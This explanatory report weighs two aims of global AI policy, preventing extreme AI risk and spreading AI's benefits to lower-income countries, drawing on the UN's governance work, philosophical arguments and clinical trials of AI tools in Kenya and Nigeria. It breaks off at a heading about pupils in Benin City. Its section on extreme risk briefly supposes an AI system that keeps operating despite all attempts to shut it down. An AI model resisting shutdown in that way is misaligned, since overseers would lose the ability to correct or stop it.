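# Extreme AI risk and AI's benefits for lower-income countries: can policy pursue both?

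## The two aims and the ways they can relate

Governments have two worldwide aims for artificial intelligence (AI): to prevent catastrophes and to help people in lower-income countries benefit from the technology. Four summits addressed both aims, from Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026. The United Nations has since opened its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026.

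Before the Geneva meeting, UN News interviewed four of the people leading the UN's work on AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs its scientific panel, said that science cannot currently rule out more capable AI causing a catastrophe, either on its own or because people with bad intentions use it to cause one. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said that developing countries in particular fear falling too far behind to catch up. Neither man presented his concern as a reason to set aside the other's. It is harder to say whether one policy can address both, partly because the main terms in the debate have several meanings.

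### Who the global majority are

The global majority is the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, who make up most of humanity. In policy texts, the term roughly means low- and middle-income countries, but it began outside policy. The British educator Rosemary Campbell-Stephens used it by 2003 in her work on training school leaders, in response to words such as "ethnic minority". She applied it to people, wherever they lived. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) applies it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation and whose communities others have classed as racial minorities.

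"Global South" is one of three older labels for many of the same countries. It is a political term and geographically inaccurate. Project Syndicate's *What Is the Global South?* (2023) points out that most people, including Indians and Chinese, live north of the equator. *The Term "Global South" Is Surging. It Should Be Retired* (Patrick and Huggins, 2023) argues that the term is too coarse for the variety of countries it covers. *A Closer Look at the Global South* (Hogan and Patrick, 2024) interprets the term's revival as a sign of lasting frustration with inequality in the global order, which may explain why people still use it despite the criticism.

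"Developing countries" is a statistical label that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, applies to Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. The World Bank sorts economies only by national income per head. For the year to June 2026, it classed economies at or below $1,135 as low-income and those above $13,935 as high-income. These groups affect which countries can get cheap loans, and a country can change group for reasons other than economic growth. Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026).

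Four countries show where the labels part company.

| Country | UNCTAD label | World Bank income group, from July 2026 | Global majority by region? | Global majority by income? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Developing | High | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Developing | High | Yes | No |
| China | Developing | Upper-middle | Yes | Yes |
| India | Developing | Lower-middle | Yes | Yes |

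A programme that gave free AI tools only to Singapore and Abu Dhabi would reach the global majority by region but no lower-income country. The second aim therefore calls for the income test. China passes both the regional and income tests but is still a poor fit. Tammsaar observed that the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are mostly in the United States and China. Okolo and Raji treat China as an exception in AI resources and credit it with 69.7% of the world's AI patents, against 14.2% for the United States. A gain for China is thus weak evidence of a gain for Malawi. India is the best fit of the four, though its growing AI capabilities also set it apart from the poorest countries.

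### Extreme risk and the harms already here

Extreme risk is the chance that AI causes death or lasting loss of control on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or systems that escape human control. For example, a terrorist might use a frontier system to design a pathogen, or a system might keep operating despite all attempts to shut it down.

Other harms are already happening. Criminals use AI to imitate voices and faces for fraud, governments use it for surveillance, and biased systems treat some groups worse than others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60% of them involved failures of robustness and digital security, breaches of rights and privacy, or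 lapses in transparency and accountability. The rise is hard to interpret because the count grows with the number of AI products and with press attention as well as with harm. The count is also little help in judging extreme risk, for which the evidence has to come from tests of what systems can do and arguments about what more capable ones might do.

The border between the two is not sharp. The skills that let an AI system break into a bank account could, at a higher level, bring down a power grid, and Zeng and colleagues warn of failures that spread across energy, transport and finance. But the distinction matters in diplomacy, because two delegations can both ask for "safety" and want different things. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, as Okolo and Raji describe it, sorts risk under four headings:

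- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' demand for water
- system-level risks, such as bias and weak data protection
- structural risks, among them unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of native knowledge

As described, the African Union's list has no separate heading for mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. A summit that delivered everything on the list might leave extreme risk unchanged. Likewise, a treaty against AI-designed pathogens would do nothing about a biased lending system in Lagos.

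### Three meanings of "benefit"

The word "benefit" covers at least three things. The simplest is the use of AI products, such as a nurse checking a diagnosis or a farmer asking about a crop disease. People need electricity, an internet connection and a product that works in their language, and Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. One cheap way to make AI available is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards, so open-weight models also come up in arguments about risk.

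A country can use AI without earning much of the income from it. When a firm in Nairobi subscribes to an American AI service, it gets the use of the service, but much of the profit, research wages and tax revenue arises in the United States. Okolo and Raji describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which leading companies offer higher salaries and better equipment, researchers move to them, and the countries those researchers leave find it harder to build an AI industry.

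The third meaning is a say in the rules, which can come without the other two. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue and told UN News that some countries are still struggling with connectivity and public infrastructure. The reverse also happens when millions of people use a product under terms their government had no part in setting.

The AI divide, the gap between countries in the power to use, adapt, build and govern AI, covers all three. This breadth makes it very hard to hold anyone to a promise to "close the divide". Free subscriptions, for example, narrow the gap in use without changing who earns income from AI or who sets its rules.

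### Four ways the aims can relate

Suppose a government puts more effort into one of the two aims. What happens to the other?

Pursuing one aim may set back the other, because they compete for the same resources. If a ministry has twenty people who understand AI, the hours they spend testing frontier models for dangerous abilities are hours they can't spend building a crop-disease service.

The two aims may be independent, so that pursuing one does not affect the other. A rule that makes frontier developers guard their models against theft does not harm a farmer who uses an AI crop service. If that service runs on a small, old model, it does not increase the danger that a frontier model will be stolen.

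The two aims may support each other. The usual example is capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and oversee AI. If Ghana set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, its staff could test in local languages and might catch a dangerous failure that testers in London missed. Ghanaian hospitals would also have better grounds for adopting the systems that passed.

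A government can also offer progress on one aim in exchange for progress on the other. For example, it might let inspectors into its large data centres, and in return a richer state might give the first country's universities access to compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. This is one form of benefit sharing, which means deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits beyond what markets would do. Benefit sharing need not carry conditions, and much of it is plain aid. An exchange differs from mutual support because the two aims are linked only by the parties' agreement. The inspections may end if the richer state stops providing compute, whereas better testing helps the Ghanaian hospitals without any agreement.

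These relations describe particular policies more than the aims themselves, and one government can face all four in the same year. People can also disagree about which relation a policy involves. Zeng and colleagues argue that export controls on AI technology make countries less able and less willing to join global safety work, so restricting access also hurts safety. Most of the institutions behind their report are Chinese, and China is the main target of American chip controls, so the claim comes from an interested party, though it could still be true.

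### Who takes part in making the rules

Of the three kinds of benefit, a say in the rules has the best-known statistic. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report, dated September 2024, of an expert group that the UN had formed the previous October. The group took seven international initiatives from outside the UN and checked which states had joined each:

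- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7 group of rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Seven of the UN's 193 member states had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, and 44 of the other 68 had joined only one or two. Whether a state had joined any was closely related to its region.

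| UN regional group | Member states | Joined none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The lower figure largely reflects the choice of initiatives. One of the texts is the G7's own, so no state outside the G7 could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, although several of the other initiatives came from groups with restricted membership or from invitation-only meetings, and a state may be absent only because it wasn't invited.

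The count also leaves out initiatives in which lower-income countries do take part, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024 (one adopted unanimously), and regional work such as the African Union's strategy. It treats all states alike, so China and India, which belong to the G20 and have about a third of the world's people, count for no more than two small island states. Membership is also a poor measure of influence. China is not among the seven, yet Chatham House says that it and the United States have an outsized influence on how AI develops and how governments regulate it. The count omits companies, though the Advisory Body itself thought that leading AI firms often have more direct influence over how people apply AI than most countries acting alone.

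The count's age also limits its use. The Advisory Body expected its survey of AI governance to go out of date within months, and two further summits and the UN's own Dialogue have followed. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still repeated the figure of seven. The count is sound evidence that most African, Asian and Latin American governments stood outside the main non-UN initiatives up to mid-2024, and a baseline for later changes.

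The Advisory Body found selective membership understandable at an early stage, when governments are experimenting. But it argued that narrow membership skews agendas, and said the major initiatives had neglected subjects that some regions prioritized, including access to computing power, control of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict.

### Five questions for any summit

A closing declaration nearly always mentions both safety and shared benefit, so the mention proves little. Five questions get further.

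1. Who had a say? The list of signatories answers this only in part. It matters more which governments saw a draft early enough to change it, and whether any subject reached the agenda because a lower-income country wanted it there.

2. What does the text promise on each aim? "Safety" may mean extreme risk or present harms, and "benefit" may mean products, income or a say in the rules. A promise that names none of these binds nobody.

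3. What money or institution backs each promise? A fund with a stated sum or a testing body with staff counts for more than an intention to cooperate, and the two aims may fare very differently here within a single document.

4. Who checks delivery? The Advisory Body found that compliance in AI governance often rests on voluntary action. The weakest arrangement leaves each signatory to report on itself, or sets no date for anyone to report.

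5. Does a mechanism join the two aims, or does the text only list them side by side? The Advisory Body's own plan for a UN dialogue leaned towards the second: of two meetings a year, one would look more at opportunities and the other more at risks. A mechanism would make something on one side depend on the other, as when a state receives compute only after it has agreed to inspections, or when one budget pays for both the crop service and the people who test it.

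## The moral case for each aim and how to weigh them

The five questions help to judge what a summit delivers on each aim, but how much it ought to deliver is a moral question. Some philosophers hold that preventing catastrophe should come before almost everything else, because so many lives depend on it. Others hold that everyone alive has a moral claim to share in what technologies such as AI produce.

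### The argument that catastrophe comes first

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) is about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. This is narrower than extreme risk. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be extreme, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom's argument has five steps.

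1. A person's life usually has significant positive value, and these values add up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. The value of a life does not depend on when the person lives, or on whether that person exists yet.
3. The future could hold a vast number of people. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, ten million billion people could live lives of normal length.
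4. An existential catastrophe would destroy most or all of that future value.
5. When outcomes are uncertain, the right way to compare policies is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability.

If ten million billion lives are at stake, cutting the chance of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, is worth 100 million lives. That is a hundred times as much as saving a million people today. Bostrom also gives much larger estimates, which allow for settlement in space and for minds that run on computers.

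Nearly all of this value belongs to people who do not exist yet. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by fellow philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the war that kills everyone ends a civilisation that might have continued for a billion years.

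Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, brought similar ideas to a wider public in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In an earlier 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, he argued that the welfare of future generations should be our first moral concern, whether one's ethics rest on consequences, rules, virtue or common sense. Bostrom also lists reasons that do not depend on adding up lives, such as a duty to hand on what earlier generations left us, but he accepts that different moral theories may give prevention very different priority. A duty to hand on civilisation is a strong reason to prevent extinction, but it gives no figure to compare with the benefits of a vaccination campaign. Only the argument that adds up lives implies that a tiny cut in risk outweighs an enormous present gain.

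Bostrom turns the argument into a rule he calls "maxipok": maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He describes it as a rule of thumb at best, since people clearly have other moral goals.

### Unknown odds, discounting and present need

Critics can first question the probabilities. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question often put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%, but he says such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement. He replies that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, you have reason to stay out. He adds that when a scientific analysis finds a minute risk, the chance that the analysis is mistaken can easily be larger than that risk.

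This is a good reply to anyone who treats an unmeasured risk as zero, but it helps much less with risk reductions of millionths of a percentage point. Nobody can tell whether a particular treaty lowers the risk by that much or raises it by as much, for instance by prompting a rival state to hurry. Bostrom himself warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies, and that this could easily increase risk. The argument is stronger for measures with effects large enough for evidence to show at least whether they raise or lower the risk.

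Discounting is the standard practice of giving less weight to costs and benefits that come later. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), American agencies use annual rates between 2% and 7%. Even a low rate gives the distant future almost no weight. Bostrom's ten million billion lives, spread evenly over a billion years, come to ten million lives a year. At a 3% discount rate, all of them together are worth about 330 million lives today. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth about three lives instead of 100 million.

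Whether this defeats the argument depends on why one discounts. The two usual reasons, which Shulman and Thornley give, are that money has other uses and that people prefer good things sooner. The first is a reason to discount money, because a dollar invested now can buy more later, but it does not make a later life less valuable. As for the second, it is hard to see why the preferences of people alive today should determine how much the life of someone born in 2400 is worth. Discounting is therefore sensible for public accounts, but it is a weak reply to the premise that a life counts equally whenever it occurs.

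The objection from present need is harder to answer. A child with malaria is a particular person who will suffer if nobody helps, whereas people who never come into existence suffer nothing, and many of us do not regard their absence as an overwhelming loss. Opinion on this seems unsettled. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. The prompts may have either helped respondents think or steered their answers.

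The argument also sets no natural limit on how much a government should give up to reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley say that it "overshoots" because a government that followed it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in risk, and would soon lose voters' support. In a poor country, following it could mean closing malaria clinics to pay for bunkers.

A defender can answer that equal concern for future people is compatible with limits on what a state may demand of people alive today. Most people who believe that everyone matters equally, wherever they were born, do not conclude that they must give away nearly all they own. This answer is fair, but anyone who accepts such a limit must give up the claim that a tiny cut in risk outweighs any present good.

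### Counting only people now alive

Carl Shulman, an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, try to make the case for reducing catastrophic risk without counting future generations. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take most of their risk estimates from Ord. The estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war.

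If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Because the world has fewer than nine billion people, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. So the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

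Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control work and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1 points | about 0.055 points |
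| American lives saved, in expectation | × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | × $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it comes after ten years | discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | × 80% | $517 billion |

The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. It is the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the highest of the discount rates. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

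The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of how much the package would cut the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match ours as far as anyone can tell, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more space than they have. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so if the true cut were half of 0.1, the costs would exceed the benefits.

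Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, even though AI is the largest risk in the inputs. The smaller cost of AI work strengthens the case for it. At the same cautious valuation, $10 billion pays for itself if it cuts the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

Part of the case for spending on pandemic prevention rests on past pandemics rather than forecasts of an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, so the case for spending to reduce AI risk still depends on forecasts.

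### What the sums mean for a poor country

Shulman and Thornley write about the United States and say that their points apply elsewhere with modifications. For a low-income country, the modifications are large. In a hypothetical country of 20 million people that values a statistical life at $100,000, the same worldwide cut of 0.1 points would save about 11,000 citizens in expectation, which would be worth about $560 million to the country after discounting. If the country put $1 million toward the package's $400 billion cost and bought a proportionate share of the cut, its citizens would receive benefits worth about $1,400. An American contribution of the same size would bring Americans benefits worth about $1.6 million.

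Much of the gap exists because cost-benefit analysis measures what people are willing to pay, and poor people can't pay much. So the low figure does not mean that their lives matter less.

The contribution is still a poor use of the country's money if we count lives instead of dollars. The country's $1 million would save about 0.03 of a life among its own people. If its health ministry could save a life for $5,000, the same money would save 200. Even a donor who cared equally about everyone alive might hesitate, because $400 billion for five million expected lives worldwide is $80,000 a life. The donor might do far better by funding the cheapest parts of the package, which could include AI safety.

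So the analysis gives this government little reason to pay for the package, though it does give a reason to want the package to exist. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone faces the same risk of dying in a global catastrophe, so people in poor countries have as much to lose as Americans. The government gains from American spending whether or not it contributes, and it can press for that spending at little cost.

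Shulman and Thornley also point out that cooperation makes more measures worth funding. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail a cost-benefit test for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but could pass for a coalition that shared the cost. A poor country might join such a coalition by contributing votes, negotiators' time or health data instead of money. Some measures would also benefit that country directly, such as better disease surveillance, which detects cholera as well as engineered viruses.

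### Five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) begins with two inventions. In the 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died who might have been saved. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think advanced technologies should be shared as the seat belt was.

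Their central claim is that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from technologies that are both transformational and highly beneficial. They expect AI to qualify but do not assume it. Useful products would satisfy this entitlement, and a share of the income might too, but a chance to benefit that someone can't use would not. They treat having a say in the rules as a separate matter. Both work at Google DeepMind, which would bear some of the duties they describe, though the paper gives their own views.

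The most familiar argument for extending AI's benefits to lower-income countries is based on human rights. People have rights to the basics of a decent life, such as food, health care and education. If a technology is necessary for securing those basics, or is the best feasible means, people have a claim to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet necessary in most cases.

They also accept that the claim is "capped", which is a more serious limit. Once people have the basics, human rights give them no further claim on anyone's technology. They reply that the cap is a long way off in a world where one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. The cap may also rise, because what counts as a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology of the time.

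Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such cap. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely only on the principle that someone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it, not on the more demanding view that everyone must always bring about the best possible result. Building advanced AI takes so much money and effort that the principle may not seem to apply. They reply that cost should be judged relative to the gain, which could be vast, though they grant that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters. Their reply is more convincing for sharing AI than for building it, because by the time a company decides whom a finished system should serve, it has already spent the development money, and each extra user adds comparatively little cost.

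A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a high-income country. The argument from the contingencies of birth is based on the premise that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Access to major technologies strongly affects people's chances in life, so those who control the technologies should help make those chances fairer.

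A libertarian in the tradition of Robert Nozick could agree that the child is unlucky but deny that bad luck creates duties for people who did not cause it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's defence against this objection is weak. They say that supporters may simply keep their position, since most people give fairness real weight in ordinary life, and they draw further support from their argument about the world economy. They have a better answer to those who would rather send money than technology, which is that rich countries are not sending enough money. The fairness claim still applies once basic needs are met, but it weakens as life chances become more equal.

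Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the term "global tree of knowledge" for the stock of ideas and methods that people have built up over millennia, together with the schools, laboratories, power grids and workers that keep adding to it. AI developers depend on all of this, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh infer that developers owe a fair return both to the practice of science and to the people who contribute to it now.

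Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public good do not normally have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and earn money from it. Another difficulty is that some people, such as a young child or a fisher on a remote island, may have contributed nothing to machine learning. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the claim to a share may not be strictly universal unless humanity also owns some natural resources in common. They argue that, in practice, nobody can trace who contributed what, so the best policy is to ensure that everyone gains. That is reasonable as a policy, but it does not show that the fisher is owed anything. The argument does not depend on poverty and would apply even if everyone had enough.

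The last of the five is about global economic institutions. Powerful states enforce the rules of trade, finance and migration. People can't opt out of these rules, which profoundly affect their lives. Many philosophers think a system with these features has to meet standards of justice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the present one fails even modest standards, given that 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children have stunted growth.

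Yet AI developers did not write the trade rules, and the obvious remedy is to change them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that wealthy states may have the first duty to provide a remedy. They argue that developers share this duty because they profit from the system, and because when states do not act, responsibility passes to whoever can. This argument would no longer hold if the rules became fair.

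Together, the five make a *pro tanto* case, meaning a genuine moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rule out exclusive benefit, but they allow inventors a larger share and do not say how much each person should get beyond "something significant". Their conclusion is therefore more useful for rejecting policies that leave whole countries with nothing than for setting the size of a fund.

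### Whether the two cases conflict

The two cases have a common basis. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that where people are born should not determine how well they live, and Bostrom argues that when they are born should not affect how much they count. Ord has acted on both ideas. According to Andy Fitch, who interviewed him about *The Precipice*, Ord's work on global poverty led him to found Giving What We Can, whose members have pledged more than $1.5 billion to charities, and he later turned to threats to humanity's future.

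The two moral cases also concern many of the same people. A catastrophe that killed five billion people would kill many of those with the strongest claims to benefit from AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers may have to restrict knowledge that people could use for harm, and suggest that developers could then deliver the benefit through safer tools and services. They also mention, but don't develop, the idea that people exposed to the risks of a new technology may deserve compensation. On that view, a villager who runs some risk from frontier AI and gets nothing from it can complain about both the risk and the lack of benefit.

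A conflict of principle does arise if one applies the expected-value argument without limits. Any reduction in extinction risk, however small, would then outweigh the good any clinic could do. Bostrom thinks that even saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves. A health minister who reasoned this way would judge a malaria programme by its effect on humanity's survival, which nobody knows how to estimate. Bostrom describes maxipok as a rule of thumb, which leaves room to avoid that conclusion.

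Once both sides accept limits, they can agree that each aim matters and still compete for money and staff. They can also disagree over particular actions, such as releasing an open-weight model or slowing AI development, which would delay benefits as well as dangers.

### Ranking an aim and spending the next dollar

Ranking two aims means judging which matters more overall, for example by asking which failure would be worse. A budget decision depends on what one more dollar would achieve, given what everyone has already spent. The aim that matters more may not be the one where the next dollar does more good, because funders usually take the best opportunities first.

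Shulman and Thornley show why with an example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is then 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of the outbreak, and an early-warning system would halve the chance that it becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. Once one is in place, adding the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point, for the same price.

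A hypothetical foundation has $5 million to divide between preventing catastrophe and equipping rural clinics with AI tools. Its trustees rank preventing catastrophe first because a catastrophe could kill five billion people. Their advisers estimate how many people now alive each additional $1 million would save.

| Each successive $1 million | Lives saved by preventing catastrophe (expected) | Lives saved by clinics (expected) |
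|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 150 |
| Second | 200 | 140 |
| Third | 100 | 130 |
| Fourth | 50 | 120 |
| Fifth | 25 | 110 |

The trustees should spend the first $2 million on preventing catastrophe. A third million spent there would save 100 people, while the first million spent on clinics would save 150, so the trustees should fund clinics next, even though they still rank that aim lower. The best division is $2 million for preventing catastrophe and $3 million for clinics, which saves 1,020 people in expectation, compared with 775 if all $5 million went to preventing catastrophe.

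The result depends on counting only people now alive. In the table, the fourth million spent on preventing catastrophe saves 50 people out of five billion, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of catastrophe by one millionth of a percentage point. If humanity could never recover from the catastrophe, Bostrom's calculation would value that cut at 100 million future lives, and the clinics would get none of the money.

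Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments give future generations as much weight as present citizens are willing to pay for. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges that mainly serve the distant future. This is a middle course, since future people would get some of the budget but not all of it.

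The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose an ambassador has ten working hours left before negotiators close the text of a declaration. Thirty governments already back its clause on catastrophic risk, and her support would not change the text. A clause on access to compute for universities in poorer countries has no sponsor, and ten hours of calls might get it included. She can believe that preventing catastrophe matters more and still spend all ten hours on the compute clause. If the catastrophic risk clause were one government short of adoption, she should work on that first.

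## What AI has done so far for people in lower-income countries

There are almost no real figures like those in the invented foundation example, where advisers could say how many lives each extra million would save in rural clinics. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), entrepreneurs, researchers and civil society groups have built thousands of AI applications, but definitive evidence that AI is speeding up growth, creating better jobs or improving public services at scale is hard to find. In health care, only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

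Many claims of success are based on the number of users, which shows that people have a tool but not that it helps them. Others are forecasts. To find out whether a tool has made people healthier, better educated or richer, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who went without it, preferably by assigning the tool at random. A few teams have made such comparisons.

### Clinics in Nairobi and Kano

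Penda Health runs a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship but no medical degree. In early 2025 Penda gave some of them AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). As the clinician fills in the medical record, the model reviews each part and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may then ignore.

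*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the first roll-out, in which Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 outside doctors rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors and took part in the analysis.

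Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a stricter test at the same company, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Three of the fifteen authors work for Penda.

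*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. A software error disrupted the random ordering of the plans in the first weeks, so the ratings come from 491 later visits. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, and had academic doctors review the notes on 59 patients.

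| How the researchers judged the care | Study | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside doctors read the records | Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Experts read the records | Agweyu and colleagues | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher, of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher |
| Academic doctors read the notes | Abaluck and colleagues | Share of plans with an error down 16 points |
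| Physicians who had examined the patients rated the plans | Abaluck and colleagues | Share of plans with an error down 0.9 points, not significant |
| Laboratory tests | Abaluck and colleagues | No significant rise in cases detected |
| Patients answered a call after eight days | Korom and colleagues | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3%, not significant |
| Experts counted treatment failures within 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues | 2.2%, against 2.0%, not significant |

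"Not significant" means a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Doctors who read the notes saw clear gains, while the other checks found little or nothing. Those doctors knew only what the clinician had written down, so a tool that improves record-keeping could make care look better to them. The Kano study somewhat supports this explanation, because the physicians who examined the same 59 patients saw no significant gain. But much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors expected treating these patients to do more good, and may have been right about the long run.

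The Penda trial's result is less negative than the raw failure rates suggest. Individual clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. That means between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. Penda already audits its care closely, so the tool might help more in a weaker public clinic, though the trial can't show that.

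Even a small benefit might justify the expense, since the model cost four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about fifteen cents per patient. The four-cent figure excludes the cost of building and running the system around the model. Nobody traced a serious injury or death to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

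Health workers in Kano and at Penda often misjudged AI advice, although developers often promise that a human will catch the machine's mistakes. In Kano, they followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer to the physician's plan. They also added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that mostly came back negative. At Penda, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20%. The experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

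### Pupils in Benin City

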